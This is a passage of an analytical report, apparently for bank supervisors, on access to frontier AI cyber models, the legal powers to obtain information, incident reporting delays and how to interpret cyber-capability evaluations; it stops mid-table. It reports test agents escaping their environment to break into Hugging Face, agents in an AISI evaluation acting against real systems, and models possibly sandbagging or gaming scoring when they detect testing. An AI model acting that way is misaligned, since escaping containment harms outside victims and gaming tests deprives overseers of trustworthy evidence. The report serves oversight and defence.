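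British banks were still waiting for access to Mythos on 29 May. Milliken's *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says* reports that Bailey said Anthropic was willing to let them try the model, but that this had been "somewhat caught up in the process with the U.S. administration". He could not explain why the process differed between companies. Anthropic had quarrelled with the administration over how the military could use its models, but Bailey did not say that this was the cause. AISI had already tested Mythos by then, so Britain had good information about the model's general ability, but its banks still could not use it to look for flaws in their own systems.

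**June.** On 2 June Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. The new countries included:

- Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden in the EU
- Switzerland
- Australia, Canada, India, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea

The organisations included the New York Stock Exchange, the EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, and Swift, which carries payment messages between banks. Some EU countries still had no access, according to the ESRB.

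A week later Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. It offered Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of those safeguards removed, went only to selected defenders and infrastructure companies.

Then on 12 June a US export control directive barred foreign nationals from using either version. The government was concerned that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and make it look for software flaws. Accounts differ on who lost access. Crisanto and colleagues describe a block on non-US citizens, while the ESRB says that Anthropic had to suspend the affected models for all customers to comply. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Suspends Mythos Access Following Government Security Concerns* (2026) says the company disabled "some access". A block on all customers is plausible as a first step, because a company cannot easily tell which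 employees of an American bank are US citizens.

The government relaxed the restrictions for Americans first. By 28 June it had let Anthropic restore some access to Mythos 5, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gets Greenlight From US to Restore Mythos Access* (2026). Crisanto and colleagues report that this covered 100 vetted US organisations, including banks and government agencies. On 1 July the government lifted the directive after Anthropic added a safeguard against the bypass. Requests that triggered Fable 5's security controls now went to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to Crosman's *Anthropic is restoring Fable 5, but questions linger* (2026).

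Foreign organisations had lost access for 19 days, some of them only ten days after joining Glasswing. If the interruption had come during a serious attack, American banks would have regained access to the model before foreign ones. *UK financial regulators’ tone shifts on AI after frontier models access shock* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that UK financial regulators sharpened their warnings about AI after the episode.

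Since July, banks outside the United States have again been able to use Mythos if Anthropic admits them, but they cannot count on keeping access. In October Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, cited recent White House decisions to block Anthropic and OpenAI from sharing tools with Britain. *Britain's reliance on US cloud giants alarms its politicians* (Straits Times, 2026) reports her remarks but does not specify which tools were blocked or for how long. She was arguing that Britain depends too much on American technology, so she had reason to stress the point. Still, no publicly known agreement between governments guarantees foreign supervisors access to the next model.

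OpenAI was more open with its models. It released GPT-5.5 to the public on 23 April, so any supervisor could buy access to a model of similar strength to Mythos a few weeks after the scare began. In May it offered GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version with looser restrictions, to selected defenders, and planned to include European governments and EU bodies. In late June it offered GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners and told the US government who they were. So even OpenAI's policy gave the US government information that other governments may not have had.

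### What access does and does not reveal

Banks and supervisors with access to a model can test it themselves rather than take the developer's results on trust. A bank can try the model on its own software and tell its supervisor what the model finds. A supervisor can repeat a published test, or give the model a program with flaws the supervisor already knows about and count how many the model finds.

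What a supervisor can learn from access to a model depends on which version it gets. A supervisor with access only to Fable 5 can learn how well its safeguards hold up, but will learn less about what the underlying model could do without them. Access also won't show the supervisor who else is using the model or what misuse the developer has detected. Much of that information has been available only to the developer.

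Anthropic is now giving up some of its access to customers' prompts and responses. On 23 November it began rolling out a system that lets business customers keep 30 days of these records on their own cloud services. Anthropic's software scans the records occasionally and alerts both the customer and Anthropic if it finds signs of a sophisticated attack. Metz explains that the customer holds the encryption keys, so Anthropic cannot read the data. The company says it developed the system with more than 100 customers, including investment banks.

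This could be an improvement for a financial supervisor, which can order a bank it supervises to produce records but could not order Anthropic to do so. The supervisor has to act quickly, because the bank does not have to keep the records for more than 30 days. However, Anthropic will be able to tell authorities less about misuse by business customers that the supervisor does not oversee, which may include a criminal who sets up a company and buys access.

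### Reports from a public evaluator

A public evaluator can learn more about a model than most customers can. AISI has tested models from several developers on the same tasks, so it can compare them in ways that aren't possible from the developers' own system cards. It also has no obvious reason to make a particular company's model look strong or weak. Public evaluations give a supervisor the best evidence of capability among the routes that do not depend on legal powers.

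AISI has no legal right to test a model, so it needs the developer's agreement, and a developer unhappy with the results could delay or refuse the next test. Its published reports may also omit details that would help attackers. A financial supervisor should therefore ask to see the unpublished results and find out which version AISI tested, how long it had for testing, and whether the developer had any say over what AISI published.

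The EU does not yet have an equivalent. According to Crisanto and colleagues, the European Commission plans to set up an evaluation capacity covering cyber security in 2027, and to work with ENISA on a secure testing platform. Until then, European supervisors will rely largely on what developers and foreign evaluators choose to share. If a second evaluator tests the same models, differences between their results could reveal mistakes that neither would find alone.

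### Two incidents that took time to surface

Of these sources, only incident reports describe harm outside a test. They can show what a model did to a real organisation and whether its developer could control it. They don't cover incidents that nobody notices, and the first version is often incomplete.

In July, models that OpenAI was testing with relaxed safeguards escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack took place on 11–13 July, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and coverage in Fortune. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

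The victim knew about the break-in before OpenAI, whose models had carried it out. An authority that relied on OpenAI for incident reports would have heard nothing for at least four days, even though the incident was public. Stricter reporting rules alone would not have helped much, because OpenAI could not report the break-in until it noticed what its agents were doing.

The size of the incident took longer to establish. In late August METR, a research group that tests AI models, reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Yet in September Crisanto and colleagues still described "an agent" acting alone. They relied partly on OpenAI's and Hugging Face's own accounts. Hugging Face reported limited unauthorized access to its internal data and credentials, and no changes to the public parts of its site.

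Anthropic admitted to incidents of its own within days of OpenAI doing the same. Pinsent Masons' *Frontier AI* reports that some commentators suspected the companies of showing off how powerful their models were. That suspicion is harder to believe in the Hugging Face case, because the victim disclosed it first and outsiders investigated it, but it is still a fair reason to want someone other than the developer to confirm such reports.

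The other case took much longer. In June, someone or something gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of the access in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, at least 72 days after the event. Depending on the exact dates, OpenAI took between one and three months to learn of the access, then another 10 to 40 days to tell the government.

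For a bank, a delay of 72 days would be serious even if the intruder did no visible damage, since stolen passwords may still work. An authority can check a developer's reports against reports from victims, internet providers and security companies. If a victim reports an attack that the developer has not mentioned, the authority can ask the developer about that attack. In the Medicare case, an authority might have found a match earlier if the portal's records showed the access.

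### What the law lets authorities demand

The European Commission has the strongest legal power to obtain information from developers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. It can demand documents and, if those are insufficient, test the model itself or appoint experts to do so. A developer that refuses or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large developer, that could be hundreds of millions of euros, which makes its answers to the Commission more credible than unverified statements in a briefing, where there is no penalty for a false statement.

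Developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents, and assess and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks. These are risks of large-scale harm from a model, a much broader category than threats to the financial system. A developer could therefore comply by studying attacks on software in general, without considering how a bank would cope with them.

The Act also may not cover a model before it is offered in the EU, which is when supervisors most want information about it. In April Anthropic had not offered Mythos Preview to organisations in the EU, so the Act might not have applied to it even if the Commission's powers had already been in force. A developer that keeps a dangerous model out of the EU may therefore have to give European authorities less information about it.

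DORA lets financial authorities directly demand information from critical third-party providers, inspect them and recommend changes to how they manage their risks. Providers must also give the authorities annual risk analyses and regular reports, and about 30 staff carry out the supervision, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*. ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) names 19 companies, including Google Cloud, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, but not Anthropic or OpenAI.

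The DORA third-party list has links to frontier AI through Google, which builds frontier models, and Microsoft, which sells banks access to OpenAI's. But the Google company on the list is Google Cloud's European subsidiary, and the people who know what Google's next model can do work elsewhere in the group. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reported in January that the authorities' control over cloud providers might be limited even where the list included their EU subsidiaries. Still, Pinsent Masons says the authorities have started asking some designated providers how they assess and reduce risks from frontier AI.

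The way authorities choose these providers makes it hard to add a developer on the grounds that its model is dangerous. They start with banks' registers of technology contracts. Libnanews' *Banks* explains that they then consider how many firms depend on a supplier, how important the supported services are, and how hard the supplier would be to replace. A developer that few banks use would therefore not qualify, even if its model could break into any bank, while one that many banks use for routine office work might. A provider can also volunteer for designation, but a frontier developer has little obvious reason to.

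Britain's regime works in much the same way. Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle came under it on 13 July. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). None of the nine companies is a stand-alone AI developer.

UK regulators can gather information from technology providers designated by the Treasury, but only about the services that matter to the whole financial sector, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. If the Treasury designated Anthropic because banks relied on Claude to process documents, regulators could ask what would happen if Claude stopped working. They probably could not use the same power to ask what a criminal could do with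 Mythos.

The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that in April MPs on the Treasury Committee criticised the Treasury for not committing to bring major AI and cloud companies into the critical third parties regime by the end of 2026. After the July designations, the committee said that the government might have to add specific AI firms, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026). Anthropic's growing business with banks strengthens the case for doing so. But Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties* explains that the process takes about six months, because the company has three months to make its case and the Treasury then has up to three more to decide. If Bailey is right that a model lasts two or three months, two or three newer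 models will have appeared by the time the regulators can ask about the one that worried them.

**In the United States**, federal testing of models before release is mostly voluntary. An executive order on AI and security set up a clearing house, Gold Eagle, to coordinate finding and patching flaws in critical infrastructure. The order did not require developers to get a licence or clear models with the government before release, according to Crisanto and colleagues. On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls and external auditors, which the Associated Press described as voluntary in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026). An auditor could check a developer's claims properly, but it is unclear whether a bank supervisor would see the results.

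An older law, the Bank Service Company Act, might help federal bank regulators. It lets them examine certain services that outside companies perform for banks but, like DORA, covers only services that banks use. The export directive was much more forceful. Although it did not formally demand information, it gave Anthropic a strong incentive to show the government how its safeguards worked, and Anthropic changed them within 19 days. Other governments lack that kind of leverage over an American company.

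California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers. California's requires large developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. It defines these incidents narrowly, and many of the kinds it lists involve death, injury or a risk of very large damage, so a break-in that exposed some passwords might not count. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is more relevant to bank supervisors because it places the office that will oversee developers inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers.

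### Whether the information reaches a bank supervisor

New York's arrangement is unusual because elsewhere the authority that can question a developer is generally not the one that supervises banks, so information has to pass from one to the other.

The EU's AI Act does not forbid this, but it requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and sets up no regular channel for sending reports about frontier models to the ECB. It does give national financial supervisors a role in checking banks' own high-risk AI systems, such as those that score borrowers, and in that role they may ask the AI Office for information about the underlying model. The request must concern the bank's system, so a supervisor could use it to investigate lending software but not a hacking tool used by an outsider.

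California's law allows, but does not require, the state to pass incident reports to the federal government, which could include the Federal Reserve. Britain has no AI regulator with similar powers, so what supervisors there can receive depends mostly on what AISI may share under its agreements with developers. A written agreement between each AI authority and the financial supervisors would settle much of this. It could specify what information the supervisors receive, how soon they receive it, and who else may see it.

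Banks have far less time to report incidents than AI developers do. The table compares the main deadlines. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is voluntary, but Anthropic and OpenAI have signed it, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| Who reports | When the clock starts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| EU banks, major technology incidents (DORA) | When the bank classifies the incident as major | 4 hours, and normally no more than 24 hours after it became aware |
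| US banks, serious computer security incidents | When the bank determines that one has occurred | 36 hours |
| Developers, serious disruption of critical infrastructure (EU code) | When the developer learns that its model was involved | 2 days |
| Developers, serious cyber security breaches (EU code) | When the developer learns that its model was involved | 5 days |
| Developers, safety incidents (New York, from 2027) | When the developer determines that one has occurred | 72 hours |
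| Developers, critical safety incidents (California) | When the developer discovers one | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

OpenAI's notice to Australia would have missed the EU code's five-day limit even if the company had learned of the Medicare access on 31 August. It would have met a 15-day limit only if OpenAI had learned of the access on or after 26 August. These deadlines may not have applied to that incident, but they give an idea of what legislators consider reasonable.

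Shorter deadlines would not have reduced the longer delay, between June and August, because every developer deadline in the table starts only once the developer knows about an incident. A bank's deadline starts when it notices the break-in, even if it doesn't know which model the attacker used. Supervisors will therefore often hear about an attack from a bank before the developer reports it, and they could pass the details to the developer and ask it to search its records while it still has them.

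## How to judge how far a new model advances cyber capability

Once a supervisor has a new model's test results, from its developer or from AISI, the next step is to judge how big an advance the model is. Evaluators use several kinds of test, and a model can look slightly better than its predecessor on one and ten times better on another.

### Capture-the-flag tasks

In a capture-the-flag task, the evaluator plants a flaw in a program or website and hides a short piece of text, the flag, behind it. The model has to find and exploit the flaw, and it passes if it submits the flag. A computer can score the answers, so an evaluator can set many tasks and repeat each one several times.

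AISI's suite of 95 narrow tasks, in four tiers of difficulty, tests skills such as attacking websites, breaking encryption and working out how a program functions without its source code. In the expert tier, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the time, Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. All four results reflect a year of progress, since no model could complete any expert task before April 2025.

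The order of the top two models means very little. All four percentages fit a total of 105 attempts (for example, 21 tasks with five runs each). If that is right, GPT-5.5 passed 75 times and Mythos Preview 72. A few weeks earlier, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gave Mythos Preview 73%, which would have put it ahead. Whatever changed between the two reports moved Mythos Preview's score by more than the gap between the two models.

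These tasks also leave out most of what makes a real attack difficult. The evaluator has planted a flaw, so there is always something to find, whereas someone attacking a bank may spend weeks on a system with no usable weakness. Each task also tests a skill in isolation, so a model that passes every one might still be unable to combine those skills over several days.

### Cyber ranges

Evaluators test longer attacks on a cyber range, a simulated network that the model must attack from start to finish. AISI's range The Last Ones has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and can use up to 100 million tokens.

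In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. AISI then tested a later version of Mythos Preview, which finished in six of ten attempts, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. GPT-5.5 finished in three of ten.

The later version also completed Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial control equipment, in three of ten attempts. The first version had got stuck among the office computers, so its failure was weak evidence about whether it could attack the industrial equipment.

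The Last Ones is much easier to attack than a bank because AISI built a route through it and the network has no defensive tools or security staff. Models also aren't penalized for setting off alerts. A good score there therefore doesn't show that a model would succeed on a defended network. Suppose, hypothetically, that defenders had a 5% chance of catching the attacker at each of the 32 steps. A model that always succeeded on the undefended network would then get through only 19% of the time. If the chance were 10%, it would get through 3% of the time.

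AISI knew about this weakness and built harder ranges. On 1 December it published results from the hardest, Zero Energy, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research. AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The simulated network has automated protection on its machines, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and a separate workstation for administrators.

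Nobody planted a route through this network, and the NCSC's reviewers did not find a complete path to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. The models were given a computer connected to the network but no login details. Their only goal was to recover a scrambled form of an administrator's password.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and a technical fault cut short another. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

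The models formed hypotheses about the protected services, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, rather than following a list of known tricks. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges. This behaviour makes Zero Energy better evidence than The Last Ones of what a model can do on a network that nobody has prepared for it.

However, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that AISI had misconfigured a router in the range. This let the models disguise their connections as internal ones and reach protected servers without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, so they skipped part of the attack that AISI had meant to test. The range also still had no security team to notice them, so the objection about defenders applies to Zero Energy as well.

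### How much ten runs can establish

A run on a range can take many hours and tens of millions of tokens, and AISI often does only about ten runs per model. With so few, luck can make a large difference to the score.

Statisticians express this with a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true success rates that fit the result. One good method for small samples is the Wilson interval. It includes a possible true rate p if the observed rate is no further from p than

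1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

where n is the number of runs. The first version of Mythos Preview finished three of ten runs, an observed rate of 30%. To check whether its true rate could have been 60%, put p = 0.6 and n = 10 into the formula. The largest permitted distance is 0.304. The actual distance is 0.3, so 60% only just fits. Repeating this for every possible rate gives an interval of about 11% to 60%. For the later version, with six of ten, the interval is 31% to 83%.

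The intervals overlap a good deal, but this alone does not settle whether the versions differ. If the two versions were equally good, chance would still split their nine combined successes six to three, or more unevenly, about 37% of the time. These ten runs of each version therefore do not establish that the later one was better at The Last Ones. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need about 40 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The later version's success on Cooling Tower is a separate reason to think it had improved.

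The Zero Energy results are less open to this doubt. Twelve successes in 12 runs give an interval of 76% to 100% for the success rate. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures cannot plausibly be bad luck. Even if it had made only three attempts, all three failures among the 15 runs would fall to it about once in 455 cases if the two models were equally good.

A confidence interval covers only chance variation between runs, though. All 12 runs used the same network with the same faulty router, so another 100 would narrow the interval without showing how the model would perform on other networks. Evaluators should still publish intervals, as AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, did for an open-weight model in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

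### Exploit-building benchmarks

Many flaws only make a program crash, and turning a crash into control of a machine is a specialised skill. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) measures that skill with 898 cases based on real flaws. Of these, 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system used on many servers.

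For each case, the model receives the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It has two hours to build an exploit that runs unauthorized code and retrieves a hidden flag. Another AI agent then checks that the model used the intended flaw.

| | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits using the intended flaw | 157 | 120 | 15 |
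| Of these, in the Linux kernel | 12 | 22 | 1 |
| Flags retrieved through any flaw | 226 | 210 | 36 |
| Exploits of the intended flaw with standard defences on | 45 | 21 | 0 |

Mythos Preview is clearly ahead of GPT-5.5 here, though it was behind on AISI's expert tasks. This time the gap is unlikely to be luck. Both models solved 91 of the cases, Mythos Preview alone solved another 66, and GPT-5.5 alone solved another 29. If the models were equally good, a split this uneven in those 95 cases would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times.

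The test set-up might explain some of the gap. Mythos Preview received extra written instructions. Anthropic also ran that model's tests, and the only judge was an agent built on Anthropic's Claude. When Wang and colleagues compared this judge with human experts, it wrongly accepted two of 28 exploits that used an unrelated flaw. At that rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 exploits would be mistakes, too few to change the models' ranking.

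But the order changes in the kernel cases, where GPT-5.5 built nearly twice as many exploits. Wang and colleagues regard these as an especially important sign of advanced skill, because the kernel's memory is hard to predict and a failed attempt gives the attacker little information. The lead also shrinks, from 31% to 8%, if flags retrieved through unintended flaws are counted. A bank would care about those break-ins too, since they can do just as much damage.

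The table's last row is the most relevant to a well-run bank. The main results come from tests without standard protections, such as placing a program's data at unpredictable addresses in memory. When Wang and colleagues turned these protections on and reran the successful cases, Mythos Preview kept 45 of its 157 exploits and GPT-5.5 kept 21 of 120. These protections stopped most of the exploits, but 45 is still a lot compared with none for Opus 4.6.

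Mythos Preview succeeded in 157 cases, or 17% of the total, but the other 83% of flaws are not necessarily safe. Some may be impossible to exploit, and nobody knows how many. Wang and colleagues' experiments together produced exploits for 239 cases, so Mythos Preview solved about two-thirds of those known to be solvable. The benchmark also leaves out Windows and mobile phones. Because the model starts with a known flaw, ExploitGym does not measure how well it would find one or what it would do after breaking in.

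### Why the step looks bigger on some tests

Mythos Preview passed 1.4 times as many expert tasks as the best Claude model in the same results, and completed 1.4 times as many steps of The Last Ones. On ExploitGym it built more than ten times as many exploits as Opus 4.6, which is consistent with the smaller gains on the other two tests.

Part of the reason is that an exploit works only if every part of it works. If an exploit has five parts, a model that gets each part right 60% of the time completes 8% of its exploits, and a model that gets each part right 90% of the time completes 59%. A test that gives credit for each part will therefore score the second model 1.5 times as high as the first, while a test that counts only finished exploits will score it more than seven times as high.

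An attacker needs a finished exploit, but scores for its parts can give earlier warning because they start to rise while the number of finished exploits is still close to zero. A supervisor who tracked only completed runs of The Last Ones would have seen no progress before Mythos Preview, even though Opus 4.6 already completed an average of 16 steps.

The same thing happened with GPT-6 Astra. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, worked with OpenAI to compare Astra to GPT-5.6 Sol. The table combines the figures in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* with AISI's result.

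| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking current software and devices (226 challenges) | 15% | 38% |
| Multi-stage attacks | 27% | 59% |
| Simulated network attacks, shorter tasks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws, shorter tasks | 85% | 100% |
| Evading detection, shorter tasks | 51% | 52% |
| Zero Energy, completed runs | 0% | 100% |

Depending on the test, OpenAI could truthfully have said that the new model went from complete failure to complete success, more than doubled its predecessor's score, or barely changed. The shorter network tasks left little room for improvement because GPT-5.6 Sol already passed nearly all of them. Evasion scores didn't rise, although they had plenty of room to. This matters to banks with security teams because it suggests that the model became much better at breaking in but no better at staying hidden. The result comes from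 one company's set of tasks, so it would be worth repeating.

Labels such as "easy" and "hard" can also mislead, because a task that is hard for a person may not be hard for a model. Irregular grouped the 226 challenges by how difficult it expected them to be, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy ones and 17% of the hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top group, which Irregular calls Elite.

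The choice of test affects how far open-weight models appear to lag. AISI found that one such model performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on narrow tasks, but only as well as Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on cyber ranges. AISI put the lag at four to seven months.

### Trends in task length

AISI also tracks progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It estimates how long each of its narrow tasks would take a human expert, records how often a model succeeds at tasks of different lengths, and works out the length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes of human working time, though the model itself may be faster or slower.

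In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. A doubling time of eight months means 1.5 doublings a year, and 2 to the power 1.5 is 2.8. A doubling time of 4.7 months means about 2.55 doublings, or 5.9 times a year. The gap between the estimates grows quickly:

| Starting from 16 minutes | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
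|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 45 minutes | 1 hour 34 minutes |
| After 2 years | 2 hours 8 minutes | About 9 hours |

A supervisor can compare a new model with these trends. For a model released three months after the last one, the slower trend predicts tasks about 1.3 times as long and the faster trend about 1.6 times. A 1.5-fold increase would therefore be roughly what the supervisor should have expected, even if the developer could fairly describe it as its biggest advance yet.

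Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did considerably better than both trends predicted. AISI said it could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. Its test suite could not settle the question because it had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest took 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, and did the same with the sixth after AISI removed a limit on tokens.

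A perfect score on six tasks leaves Mythos Preview's success rate on long tasks uncertain. If the six were a random sample of long tasks, the 95% Wilson interval for the share it could solve would be 61% to 100%. The human times are also uncertain, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

The earlier trend is more robust. When AISI left out any single model, the pre-Mythos doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and it calculated 4.2 months from METR's separate tests of software work. A supervisor could reasonably plan on the faster trend and treat the eight-month estimate as out of date. But this trend describes past models and cannot show when a model will be able to get past a bank's defences. Even AISI, which builds the tests, made a wrong prediction about Zero Energy.

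### What raises or lowers a score

Two evaluators can test the same model and get very different scores, because so much depends on elicitation.

When AISI measures the trend in cyber capability, it limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare new models with old ones. It allows up to 50 million on its harder capture-the-flag tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million, so an evaluator that stopped at 2.5 million would probably have recorded a failure.

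A short time limit lowers strong models' scores more than weak models'. When Wang and colleagues raised the time limit on ExploitGym from two hours to six, Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing, because it had plateaued at about 15 exploits within half an hour. Mythos Preview kept finding more, so the two-hour limit had understated the gap between the models.

**Number of attempts.** GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of its attempts at Irregular's multi-stage attacks, but it solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once, so a developer could quote either 59% or 90%. The 90% figure is more relevant when an attacker can keep trying without being noticed, and the 59% figure when the attacker gets only one chance.

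**Tools and instructions.** A model may do better with software for analysing programs, or with instructions to keep trying. On ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.7 built seven exploits, fewer than the older Opus 4.6. Wang and colleagues found that Opus 4.7 often stopped early after classing a flaw as not exploitable. It might have scored higher with different instructions, so a low score can mean that a model stopped too soon.

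**Safeguards.** With OpenAI's normal filters on, GPT-5.5 built no exploits, and in 88% of cases the filters blocked it before it could use any tools. As with Fable 5, a test with the filters on measures the safeguards more than the underlying model. Even with the filters off, a model may refuse because of its training, as GPT-5.4 did in 36 of the ExploitGym cases, so the test may still understate what the model can do.

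**Leaked test items.** Developers train models on huge amounts of text, which may include published accounts of the software flaws used in a test. If a model has memorised the answers to 40 of 100 tasks and can solve 30% of the rest, it will score 58%, nearly twice its real ability of 30%.

GPT-6 Astra's results may be an example. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, another exploit-building benchmark, and 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A company blog post, noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model's score fell from 100% to 39% on a benchmark rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. Memorised flaws could explain the fall, but so could harder replacement tasks. An evaluator could test this by giving both sets of tasks to human experts and seeing whether their scores fall as well.

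A model that detects it is being tested might hold back, which would lower its score. It might also take risks it would avoid on a real network or try to trick the scoring, either of which could raise its score. Evaluators can look for this behaviour by reading records of what the model did and by making the test more realistic. How much it affects cyber scores is unclear, and supervisors should not assume that the error always goes in one direction.

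Skill at tests can also carry over to real targets, as the Hugging Face breach suggested. In a similar incident during an AISI cyber evaluation, agents used their internet access to act against real people and systems, and AISI paused its highest-risk tests. AISI had introduced tighter controls by October, as its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains. The Zero Energy tests ran without internet access. This made them safer, but the models could not look up techniques as a real attacker would, which may have lowered their scores somewhat.

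### A checklist, applied to GPT-6.2 Astra

GPT-6.2 Astra is a good model to practise on, because AISI has published an independent evaluation of it and OpenAI has made a specific claim. OpenAI places both Astra models at the Critical level for cyber security, the highest in its safety framework. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit zero-days in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

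1. Which version did the evaluator test? AISI tested a pre-release version on 10–13 November, and OpenAI released the model in the middle of the month. A supervisor should ask OpenAI whether it changed anything in between, since AISI has seen a later version of a model do better before.

2. What is the comparison? Against GPT-5.6 Sol, which never solved Zero Energy, the advance is huge. But GPT-6 Astra had also solved the range in every completed run, so the success rate cannot show any improvement from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2. Speed can. The median run fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4, which makes the new model nearly three times as fast.

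3. How hard did the evaluator push the model? AISI switched off its cyber safeguards and let it run for many hours without human help. Better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the result. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's advice to read its findings "as a floor, not a ceiling".

4. How many runs and how many targets were there? There were 12 runs on one network, so the result is reliable for that network and tells a supervisor much less about others.

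5. What made the target easier than a bank? It had no security team, no real users and no cloud services. AISI had turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it did not work well in the simulation. The software lacked patches from September onwards, and the faulty router gave the models extra access. AISI's "floor" therefore applies to the model's skill, and its chance of success against a bank could be much lower. On the other hand, the NCSC thinks that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

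6. Could the model have known the answers? This is unlikely, because AISI had built a new network with no planted route and kept the internet off. The model may have known about individual flaws in the Windows software, but so would a skilled attacker.

7. Who else has checked? AISI is independent of OpenAI, but nobody else appears to have published a test of GPT-6.2 Astra on a comparable network. Irregular's results are for GPT-6 Astra, and the company worked with OpenAI to produce them. AISI plans to try models from other developers on Zero Energy, which should show whether the range is harder for them or whether OpenAI's models are unusually good at it.

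8. Does the evidence support the wording of the claim? Zero Energy supports the part about new attacks on hardened targets, provided that a simulated network without defenders counts as hardened. The part about zero-days in many well-protected systems has weaker public support. GPT-6 Astra found new flaws in a widely used database and a common browser, but Irregular had turned off one of the browser's main protections, and it reported no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. A supervisor can accept that GPT-6.2 Astra is able to take over a small, reasonably secure network when nobody is watching. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results do not provide evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, and the next test needs to have one.

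## How to turn a capability finding into a judgement about banks and payment systems

To judge what GPT-6.2 Astra's success on Zero Energy means for a particular bank, a supervisor also needs facts about that bank's software, patching speed, monitoring and recovery.

Two hypothetical banks illustrate how much those facts matter. Both use a program with a newly disclosed serious flaw, and a model can turn the patch into an exploit in 12 hours. Bank A installs the patch within a day, while Bank B depends on a supplier that takes ten days. For both banks, each day of exposure brings a 2% chance of a break-in that stops payments. Bank A can restore payments in four hours, but Bank B needs three days.

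| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
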